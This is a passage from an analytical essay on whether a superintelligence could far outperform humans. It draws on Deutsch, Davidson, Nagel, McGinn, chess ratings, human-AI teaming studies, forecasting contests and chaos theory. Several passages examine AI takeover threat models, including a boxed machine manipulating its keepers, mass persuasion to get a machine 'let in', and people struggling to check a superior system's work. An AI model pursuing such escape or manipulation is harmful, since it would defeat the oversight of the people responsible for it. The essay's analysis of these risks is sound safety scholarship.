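4. Technology can remove both limits. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
5. No special organ could give another mind ideas that people can't have. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals could replace it.

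Deutsch uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program that can create explanations as people do. He concludes that people can think anything that an AGI can, so he rejects the worry that humans would be to AGIs as insects are to humans.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch answers him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If our brains lack only speed and memory, Deutsch writes, computers can make up for that, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

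The argument relies on two kinds of universality: the established result that one general-purpose computer can imitate another, and the conjecture that human minds can reach every explanation. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create all new knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He infers that every thinking thing must work the same way. In the book he allows that there could be other levels of universality, but he says that he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

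In the interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Patel that an ape could in principle run a fully human intellect. Someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons, but Deutsch guesses that its memory would be large enough. This is consistent with his conjecture, but it means that a universal brain guarantees very little about what its owner can understand. No ape today can follow quantum theory, even if a modified one might. The human advantage must therefore lie in the software, and the argument about hardware can't rule out a further step up from human software.

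Patel objected that some people don't seem to be universal either. In one American survey, 21% to 24% of adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage could not explain so large a share of the population, so the obstacle had to be what these people had learned and wanted to learn. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

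Patel then cited studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unmeasured trait might lead parents to treat both twins alike. That is possible, but he could give the same kind of answer to almost any evidence for a lasting difference in ability, which makes his thesis very hard to test.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

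Suppose a person has a printout of a machine's program and enough time and paper to follow it by hand. After many lifetimes, they would arrive at the machine's answer, but they might not understand it or even know what it is about.

The philosopher John Searle made this point with a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, and one commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses Searle's thought experiment against it. The commenter argues that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. The commenter adds that a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why anyone would want to, but couldn't work out a rule again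 after forgetting it.

Deutsch can fairly reply that he never equated running a program with understanding. If he had, he wouldn't need to ask separately whether there are concepts that people can't grasp. His main answer is that people could add hardware to their brains until they thought as fast and remembered as much as the machine. The commenter accepts that someone whose brain slowly gained new parts might come to understand anything. But that person might be unable to explain it to their earlier self. Augmentation therefore supports a claim about what people could become, but it doesn't help anyone who has to deal with a superior machine before the upgrade exists.

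### What a thousandfold difference in speed would do

Universality also holds only "given enough time". Suppose a machine has exactly the abilities of one good scientist but thinks a thousand times as fast. It does a year of thinking in just under nine hours. If its makers spend a day discussing something it said, it has the equivalent of nearly three years to prepare for their answer.

Following an idea is usually much quicker than finding it. If it takes a hundredth of the time, one person could study the machine's first year of work in ten years. By then the machine would have produced another ten thousand years of thought, which would take a century to study. Ten readers could keep up if the work divided neatly, but none of them would understand all of it. A thousand such machines would need ten thousand readers, who still couldn't follow the work quickly enough to help with a decision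 due the same afternoon.

Deutsch calls the worry about faster hardware a fallacy, "since human thought will be accelerated by the same technology". This reply depends on how soon human thought is accelerated. A faster chip immediately speeds up a program that runs on chips, but it can't speed up human thought until somebody invents a way to connect brains to chips or move a mind onto them. If that took five years, the machine in the example would have had five thousand years of thought in the meantime. So even if universality is true, the machine could still be far ahead during the period that mattered.

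Deutsch accepts large differences in what people achieve. In the essay from the Oxford Martin School, he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. He writes elsewhere that AGIs could be dangerous in exactly the way humans are. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks AGIs with full rights and a place in an open society would have no inherent tendency to violence. That is a claim about values, and it doesn't address the premise about superhuman intelligence in the argument for risk. Universality contradicts the idea that some truths are permanently inaccessible to us, but it is compatible with a very large gap in what people and machines can do by next year.

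### Davidson on thoughts that nobody could interpret

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) questioned whether we can make sense of thoughts beyond our reach. He was arguing against the belief that cultures or periods can organise experience so differently that nobody can translate between them, and was not writing about machines.

Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages whose speakers can translate one into another, so two groups have different schemes only if translation between them fails. A quick way to dismiss total failure is to say that any evidence that we couldn't interpret a creature's noises as language would also be evidence that they weren't language. Davidson believes this, but he wants an argument for it, because simply assuming it would make "translatable into English" part of the meaning of "language".

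Davidson argues that to treat a noise as an assertion, we have to credit the speaker with very specific beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating the words. People who believe in alien schemes usually say that such a scheme is more than noise because it fits reality or experience. Davidson replies that fitting all the possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

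He denies that we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed that any theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence into our language. If this is our best account of how the idea of truth works, we can't use truth to identify a scheme that resists all translation.

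Davidson also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. We would believe that the Saturnians could translate it only because they had apparently told us so, and he thinks we should then wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

Davidson argues that partial failure of translation doesn't support the idea of alien conceptual schemes either. We can begin to interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", we conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. Disagreements make sense only against a background of agreement, so Davidson concludes that we could never have good grounds for thinking that someone else's ideas were utterly unlike ours.

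The conclusion rules out less than it may seem to. A machine that speaks fluent English and agrees with us about snow, boats and most other things isn't radically alien, and Davidson allows that we can recognise local breakdowns in translation. We can also have evidence of ability without interpreting anything. If a machine wins every game and designs engines that work, people have good reason to call it capable even if they can't understand its reasoning.

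### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Edward (2009) reconstructs the exchange in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel thinks Davidson is committed to the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He calls this a form of idealism, the family of views on which reality depends on minds, and finds it "crazily self-important" at first sight because we are such a small part of the universe.

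Nagel's counterexample is people whose mental age stays at nine for life. Other adults can conceive of things that these people never will, so these people would be wrong to conclude that nothing lies beyond their understanding. Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above the people in his example. There might be truths that those beings could grasp but we never could.

Edward doesn't think this refutes Davidson. It explains why most people believe that some things may be beyond them, but Davidson's supporters already know that. They think the appeal to Tarski is a philosophical reason to give up that belief, and Nagel never discusses that appeal.

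Edward's own example is a stronger objection to the thesis, and it holds even if Davidson is right. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show how on the board. The child can't follow, and tests show that the child never will, except in simple positions. Yet the child has every concept the explanation uses, such as king, move and checkmate.

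Even if our language can express every truth, we may be unable to understand some of the sentences. Davidson argued only that other speakers can't have truths that are inexpressible in our language. He could accept that superior beings make statements we can translate word for word but never understand.

The example is also awkward for Deutsch. He would presumably say the child is short of memory or speed, which better equipment could fix. But without that equipment, the child is no more able to understand the idea than if it were beyond them in principle. An adult might be just as unable to understand a plan with ten thousand interacting parts, even if each part were simple.

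Nagel's comparison of adults with nine-year-olds shows that we can coherently describe truths beyond a given mind, including our own, but it leaves open whether any truths are beyond ours. The fact that adults surpass nine-year-olds doesn't show that anything surpasses adults to the same degree. Deutsch thinks that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to create explanations, and there may be no further threshold to cross.

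### McGinn's cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn named this possibility cognitive closure and proposed an actual case of it. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real and not at all miraculous.

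If a truth is closed to one type of mind, the limit lies in that mind and the truth itself may be ordinary, which answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that the physical world needs explaining, but it could never think of atoms, so physics would baffle it. Deutsch can reply that monkeys explain nothing, whereas people explain a great deal, so the monkey is a poor guide to our limits. That makes it more likely that no truth is closed to us, but doesn't guarantee it.

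McGinn's proposed case is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain accounts for it, but he argues that we can't discover what that property is. One of his arguments involves bats, which find their way by echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience, and to understand the theory we would need to grasp what that experience is like. He thinks we can't, because we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have. One could object that a theory might explain an experience without conveying what it feels like.

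Two of McGinn's historical examples should make us less confident in closure. He notes that John Locke appears to have been wrong in thinking that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. He also says it would be silly to claim that Cro-Magnon people could know everything. But the Cro-Magnons were modern humans, and one raised today could probably learn physics at school. Deutsch uses early humans to make the opposite point. He thinks their brains lacked nothing, but their cultures suppressed new ideas.

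Proving that humans are closed to some theory wouldn't by itself support the gap claim, because every other possible mind might be closed to it too. A quality superintelligence would have to be able to grasp a theory that humans can't. None of these philosophers shows that such a mind can exist, but Davidson's argument doesn't rule it out, and McGinn's definition makes clear what it would be.

### The argument from equipment

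Some critics attribute a machine's advantage to its resources. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who also have technology. For instance, their forecast about political prediction compares AI with trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools. This comparison is sensible because anyone who tried to resist a dangerous machine would use computers.

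A bolder version of this claim is that a superintelligence would surpass people only in its equipment. Machines have faster processors, larger memories and the ability to share what they learn with their copies, but they perform the same mental operations as people. This could well be true, but it doesn't refute the argument for risk, because it still grants that machines have these advantages. A mind that planned as people do, but a thousand times faster and in a million copies, would be a formidable opponent.

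Defenders of this version sometimes add that if a machine produced something it could never explain to people, the result would be noise, not intelligence. This defines intelligence as something humans can have explained to them, much as the shortcut Davidson rejected defines language as something that can be translated into English. But a winning chess move isn't noise, even if no one can explain why it works.

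Even with the right equipment, people may struggle to match a machine, because its speed and memory are part of it, while a person has to read a tool's output and decide what to do. Suppose a job would take a person 1,000 hours and the machine one. If the machine does 99% of it and the person does the rest in ten hours, the job takes about eleven hours. The team is about 90 times as fast as the person alone but takes about eleven times as long as the machine alone, so including the person is worthwhile only if they improve the result.

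### Do people improve on stronger machines?

For a while, humans with computers could match any mind at chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers had largely cancelled his advantage in calculation, as Deutsch would expect tools to do.

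In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people using computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and were good at deciding which positions each should examine. So people could then improve on the play of computers that were already better than they were. Chess programs have improved enormously since, so the tournament is weak evidence about how much a person could add now.

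*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The combinations usually beat the people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

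Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was better. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In a test of identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

A trial with doctors supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

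A team could always equal its stronger member by doing whatever that member recommends. When a team of a person and a machine does worse than the machine alone, it is because the person overrules the machine at the wrong times. Suppose a machine answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80. The person is right on three of the machine's five mistakes, so the two disagree on 21 questions, and the machine is right on 18 of those. The team scores 80 if the person always overrules the machine and 95 if the person never does. It could reach 98, but only if the person could pick out the three questions from the 21, which takes a good sense of when the machine is wrong.

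These experiments used older systems, and most participants had little time to learn their partner's habits. People who work with a system for years may get better at knowing when to overrule it. People can also still help where they can see a machine's weakness for themselves, such as when it miscounts the mugs in a photograph. The bird test shows how much this can help. But if machines lose those weaknesses, the fake-review test is the better guide, and it suggests that people would contribute less as machines improved.

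People facing a superior machine could get help from a second, equally capable machine. Their team might then match the first machine's ability, but only by relying on the second machine's judgement, and the people would still need a way to tell whether that judgement was good.

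## How much better than the best humans can anything get?

A mind could far outperform the best humans, as the gap claim says, only at tasks where the best humans fall well short of the best possible performance. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this distance "headroom". People have a lot of headroom in chess and none in noughts and crosses. Critics of the gap claim argue that many tasks relevant to AI risk offer little headroom because chance decides so much of the outcome.

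### Chess and noughts and crosses

Chess players score one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. If player A has an Elo rating of R_A and player B has a rating of R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If A leads by 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A player with that lead might win 98 games out of 100 and draw the other two.

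Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2,840. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, is rated around 3,650 on lists of such programs. A gap of 810 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 per game against him. This is a rough estimate, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other and those ratings may not be comparable to human ones.

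Elo ratings compare chess players with each other and don't measure how close anyone is to perfect play. If people played 99% as well as possible and programs 99.9%, the programs might still win nearly every game. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog post from August 2026, therefore looks at handicaps. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put people back ahead. Programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so the best human play is at least that far from perfect.

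Most children learn how to force a draw every time in noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence could beat them only when they were careless.

Luck can also limit a much stronger player's rating lead. If a coin toss replaced the result in half of all chess games, Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen would fall from 0.99 to 0.745, which the formula converts to a lead of about 186 points. The program would play as well as before, but its lead would shrink by more than three quarters.

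### Irreducible error

Forecasters can describe the part that luck plays more precisely. They often measure a forecast by its squared error, or Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Take an event that has a probability of 0.7 on all the information available. A forecaster who says 0.7 will have a squared error of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other forecast does better. In general, if the probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected error is

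p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce the second term to zero, but it can't affect the first, which is the irreducible error. In this example, someone who says 0.8 has an expected error of 0.22, and even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

Better information can lower the limit. Suppose a new poll lets forecasters sort such events into two groups, with two thirds having a probability of 0.95 and the other third a probability of 0.2. The average is still 0.7, but the irreducible error is now 0.0475 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, or about 0.085 overall. That is less than half of 0.21, the lowest error a forecaster could achieve without the poll.

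It is hard to say when two forecasters have the same information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes two examples. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Both sources were public, but few human forecasters would have spent the time on them. The author estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Faster research can therefore lower a forecaster's error in the same way as private information.

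### What chaos rules out

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much anyone reads. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that certain abilities have low ceilings. Its "superintelligence" is much stronger than Bostrom's, with unlimited intellect, memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. If such a mind would do badly at a task, so would any weaker one.

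They are answering the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's past weather.

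More effort brings little improvement in such a system. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise a measurement can be, so these gains eventually stop.

AI Impacts uses this argument against stories in which a machine kept in a box sets off a chain of events that ends in factories capable of killing everyone. The chain begins when the machine says something that makes one of its keepers use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. No intellect could predict every link in such a chain, which is one good reason to agree with the policy writer Dean Ball that intelligence is not omnipotence.

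Chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, with small differences growing large in less than a second. If that holds for the relevant parts of the brain, even the most accurate possible copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. A machine then couldn't test thousands of sentences on the copy to find one certain to work on the person. AI Impacts accepts that much of what people do is still predictable, at least statistically. Advertisers and confidence tricksters already influence people without simulating their brains.

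The argument from chaos is strong against a secret plan with a hundred steps fixed in advance, but much weaker against a machine that revises its plan every hour in response to events. Nobody can predict where a pinball will go after a few bounces, but a player can wait for it to come back, or choose shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. A ship's captain can likewise cross an ocean without knowing the weather on the day of arrival.

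### Does intelligence help with long-term plans?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, extend the argument from the weather to companies and countries. They grant that AI could far outperform people in many fields, including hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but deny that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy. They argue that as the time horizon grows, the most sophisticated forecasts become no better than simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

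Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm made up entirely of AIs. The human executive can ask the advisers to justify each proposal by its effect on something measurable, such as market share. The AI executive might follow a strategy that has no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is an answer to every reply. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much, so the all-AI firm would gain little from its superior executive.

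Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on cognitive tests taken for military service. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Members of parliament scored 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

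In the same data, however, chief executives of larger firms scored higher. Those at firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, those at firms with 25 to 249 scored 0.6, and those at firms with at least 250 scored 0.85. If intelligence mattered less in jobs with longer horizons and more people to manage, we would expect scores to fall as firm size increased. AI Impacts also points out that firms may accept a less intelligent leader who has more charisma. And since everyone tested was human, the scores can't show what an ability far outside the human range would achieve.

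AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the value of extra intelligence but still doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. Chaos is therefore a reason to think the gap between them is smaller than one might expect, but it doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

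A small advantage can also add up. An agent that wins 52% of its bets does hardly better than a coin flip on any one of them, but it will finish ahead about 89% of the time over 1,000 independent bets of equal size, and almost always over 10,000. This helps a company that makes thousands of similar decisions more than a government that must decide once whether to go to war. The strength of Barak and Edelman's argument depends on whether taking control of the world would require a few large gambles or many small gains.

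They also concede a large part of the gap claim by expecting AI to beat people at engineering and hacking. They don't think this would give power to a machine with its own plans, because people could defend themselves using AI systems with only short-term goals. Whether that defense is safe depends on the systems' goals and how well people can check the systems' work, as well as on how good anyone can get at strategy.

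### Is the limit at the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the testable prediction that there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations would let AI far outperform people, as it does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor see speed as people's main disadvantage but consider it irrelevant to most work. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit.

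They name two such areas. They predict that AI will be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that both predictions need some care to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. For instance, forecasters are often poorly calibrated, meaning events they call 70% likely don't happen 70% of the time, and persuaders run out of patience.

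AI Futures Project agrees that irreducible error exists but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level, since the best person in a city usually beats the best in a village. It adds that records keep being broken, and compares treating today's record as the limit to seeing the fastest sprinter reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. In 1980, for example, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with good tools then did better still.

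The reply adds that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so it would be a strange coincidence if people could achieve that score. But people play noughts and crosses perfectly without having evolved to do so, because the game is simple enough for an ordinary mind to master. Forecasters could likewise reach the limit without any coincidence if chance leaves little room for skill. Whether it does is an empirical question, which we can't settle from the history of records or the theory of evolution. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have less room for improvement than, for example, energy generation.

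Estimates of how much forecasting can still improve are very rough. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study that compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with simple statistical models. The markets reduced the error by only 3% for sports and 6% for films' box-office takings. This suggests a low ceiling, but sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched so that fans can't tell who will win. Skill seems to matter more in geopolitics. The sports markets improved on a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 in squared error, while professional forecasters at Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, improved on it by 0.13.

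The post then estimates the ceiling on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. It uses three comparisons:

- If the best possible AI improved on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would score 56.
- If it improved on the best human team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65.
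- If top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players, it would score 85.

Suppose good human forecasters give an event a 50% chance and it happens. The three hypothetical AIs would, on average, have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. If the AIs are well calibrated and half of the events that the humans put at 50% happen, the AIs' average squared errors across all those events would be 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the humans.

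All three comparisons are loose analogies, and the post calls some of its arithmetic "napkin-math". Its author thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. But even under the highest of the three estimates, the AI would often be wrong. Such an improvement would not give it the kind of dominance Stockfish has over Carlsen, though it could make a gambler or a general much more successful.

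### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasters have improved quickly enough to cast doubt on the first prediction. Metaculus runs a seasonal forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, for both people and bots. In the summer of 2025, the best-placed of Metaculus's own bots listed in *AI Forecasting in 2026* came 37th out of 551 entrants. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so much of its success against the full field may have come from taking part consistently.

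In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places in the Cup, a forecasting contest, and a bot from Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a typical Cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. In September, an AI won for the first time, and two others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

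The questions that summer included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and they competed as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

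Metaculus also runs a separate comparison that is closer to the wording of the prediction. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots did against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
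| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to count as evidence that they were better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

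A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than people. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, argues that events have falsified their predictions or soon will. For forecasting by teams, that may happen soon but hasn't yet. However, AI would also have to tie with people at some point on its way past them. If bots stay near zero for several seasons while AI improves at other work, the case for a low ceiling will be much stronger. The two seasons of 2026 are too few to tell, because the change between them was also well within the range of chance.

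Human forecasters' scores in these contests may already depend partly on AI. According to Hindustan Times, human forecasters use it for much of their research, and one who works for the forecasting company Mantic treats his firm's AI as another colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed people "simple automated tools", a description that doesn't really fit a leading language model. If the professionals' scores reflect much help from AI, a tie is weaker evidence of what people can do without it.

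ForecastBench gives a similar result but has a different weakness. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as elite human forecasters. *The Copier Line* objects that on part of the test, forecasters could see a market price for the event they were predicting. Of 527 forecasters, 442 were less accurate than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. Two forecasters who copy the market will get the same score even if one is much more capable. The result could mean that market prices are close to the limit of possible accuracy, or that the test had too few questions to detect a small improvement on them.

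Most of these contests test predictions about the next few months, but someone choosing what to do needs to know what would happen under each option. This requires answering conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. AI forecasts over several years are also largely untested, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for that long. Conditional and long-term forecasts matter most to Barak and Edelman's argument about strategy, so the rapid progress on short-term questions doesn't yet refute it.

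### Persuading people to act against their interests

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because it concerns only attempts to make people act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor included this condition because they thought earlier experiments had measured something easier. In one set of tests, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, which required no sacrifice. In another, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without being manipulated. Neither result shows that an AI could persuade an engineer, for example, to sabotage a power station against their own interest.

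Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about how persuasive a machine could be. They argue that being more intelligent helps only up to a point, as when someone tries to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone. The comparison is weaker for adults because, unlike dogs, they can respond to arguments, promises and lies.

AI Futures Project answers the prediction about persuasion the same way it answers the one about forecasting. It argues that someone who had seen only their native village could not have foreseen people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to treat the most persuasive person anyone has met as the limit. But selling computers or winning votes is very different from getting people to harm themselves, so the reply is stronger against a general limit on persuasion than against the narrower prediction.

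People may resist persuasion much more when they have a lot to lose. Researchers can't easily test this, because an ethics committee is unlikely to let them measure how many people an AI can persuade to hand over their savings. The experiments that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss therefore neither confirm nor refute their prediction.

Even if the most persuasive machine were no better than the most persuasive person, it could talk to far more people. A fraudster who approaches ten people a day and succeeds with one in a thousand will find a victim about once every hundred days. A machine with the same success rate that holds a million conversations a day will find a thousand victims daily. A low limit on persuasive skill would protect a particular guard, but it would do much less for an organisation in which any one of a million people could let the machine in.

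## How can we know an agent is better than us if we cannot follow it?

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person of superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, given in *Vinge's Law* on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, is that characters can't be much smarter than their authors. An author would need the same intelligence to know what such a character would think.

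To make a character seem smarter than themselves, authors can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or simply decide that a clever-sounding plan works. These tricks make the character look fast, but they do much less to show thoughts that the author couldn't have had.

The same difficulty seems to undermine the assessment claim. If we cannot follow a machine's reasoning, we may have no grounds for calling it superior and not just strange. The usual answer is that people can judge the results instead, but this works only where they can recognise a good result.

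### Predicting every move

Yudkowsky applied Vinge's point to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

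Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a proof by contradiction that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, but by definition nobody is as smart as a superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict better than chance. They might do much better, since a player who correctly guesses 38 of a champion's 40 moves can still lose because of the other two.

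A reader objects in a comment under the Arbital entry that someone could also predict all of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. The principle therefore holds only if time is limited.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) had already observed that the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. He thought an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and assume the computer would make it. But he warned that such predictions are precarious, partly because the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding that move.

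### Confidence about the outcome

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he means when he says that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so in any position he would guess the same move for both men. His belief is a prediction that Kasparov will probably win if the two play each other, and a win for Mr. G would be evidence against it.

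He compares this to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up. To do so, the passenger must know that the driver wants to reach the airport, knows the way and drives competently. One commenter gives the similar example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather.

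Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being confident of the outcome they will bring about. As a chess opponent gets stronger, we become less sure of their next move but more sure that we will lose.

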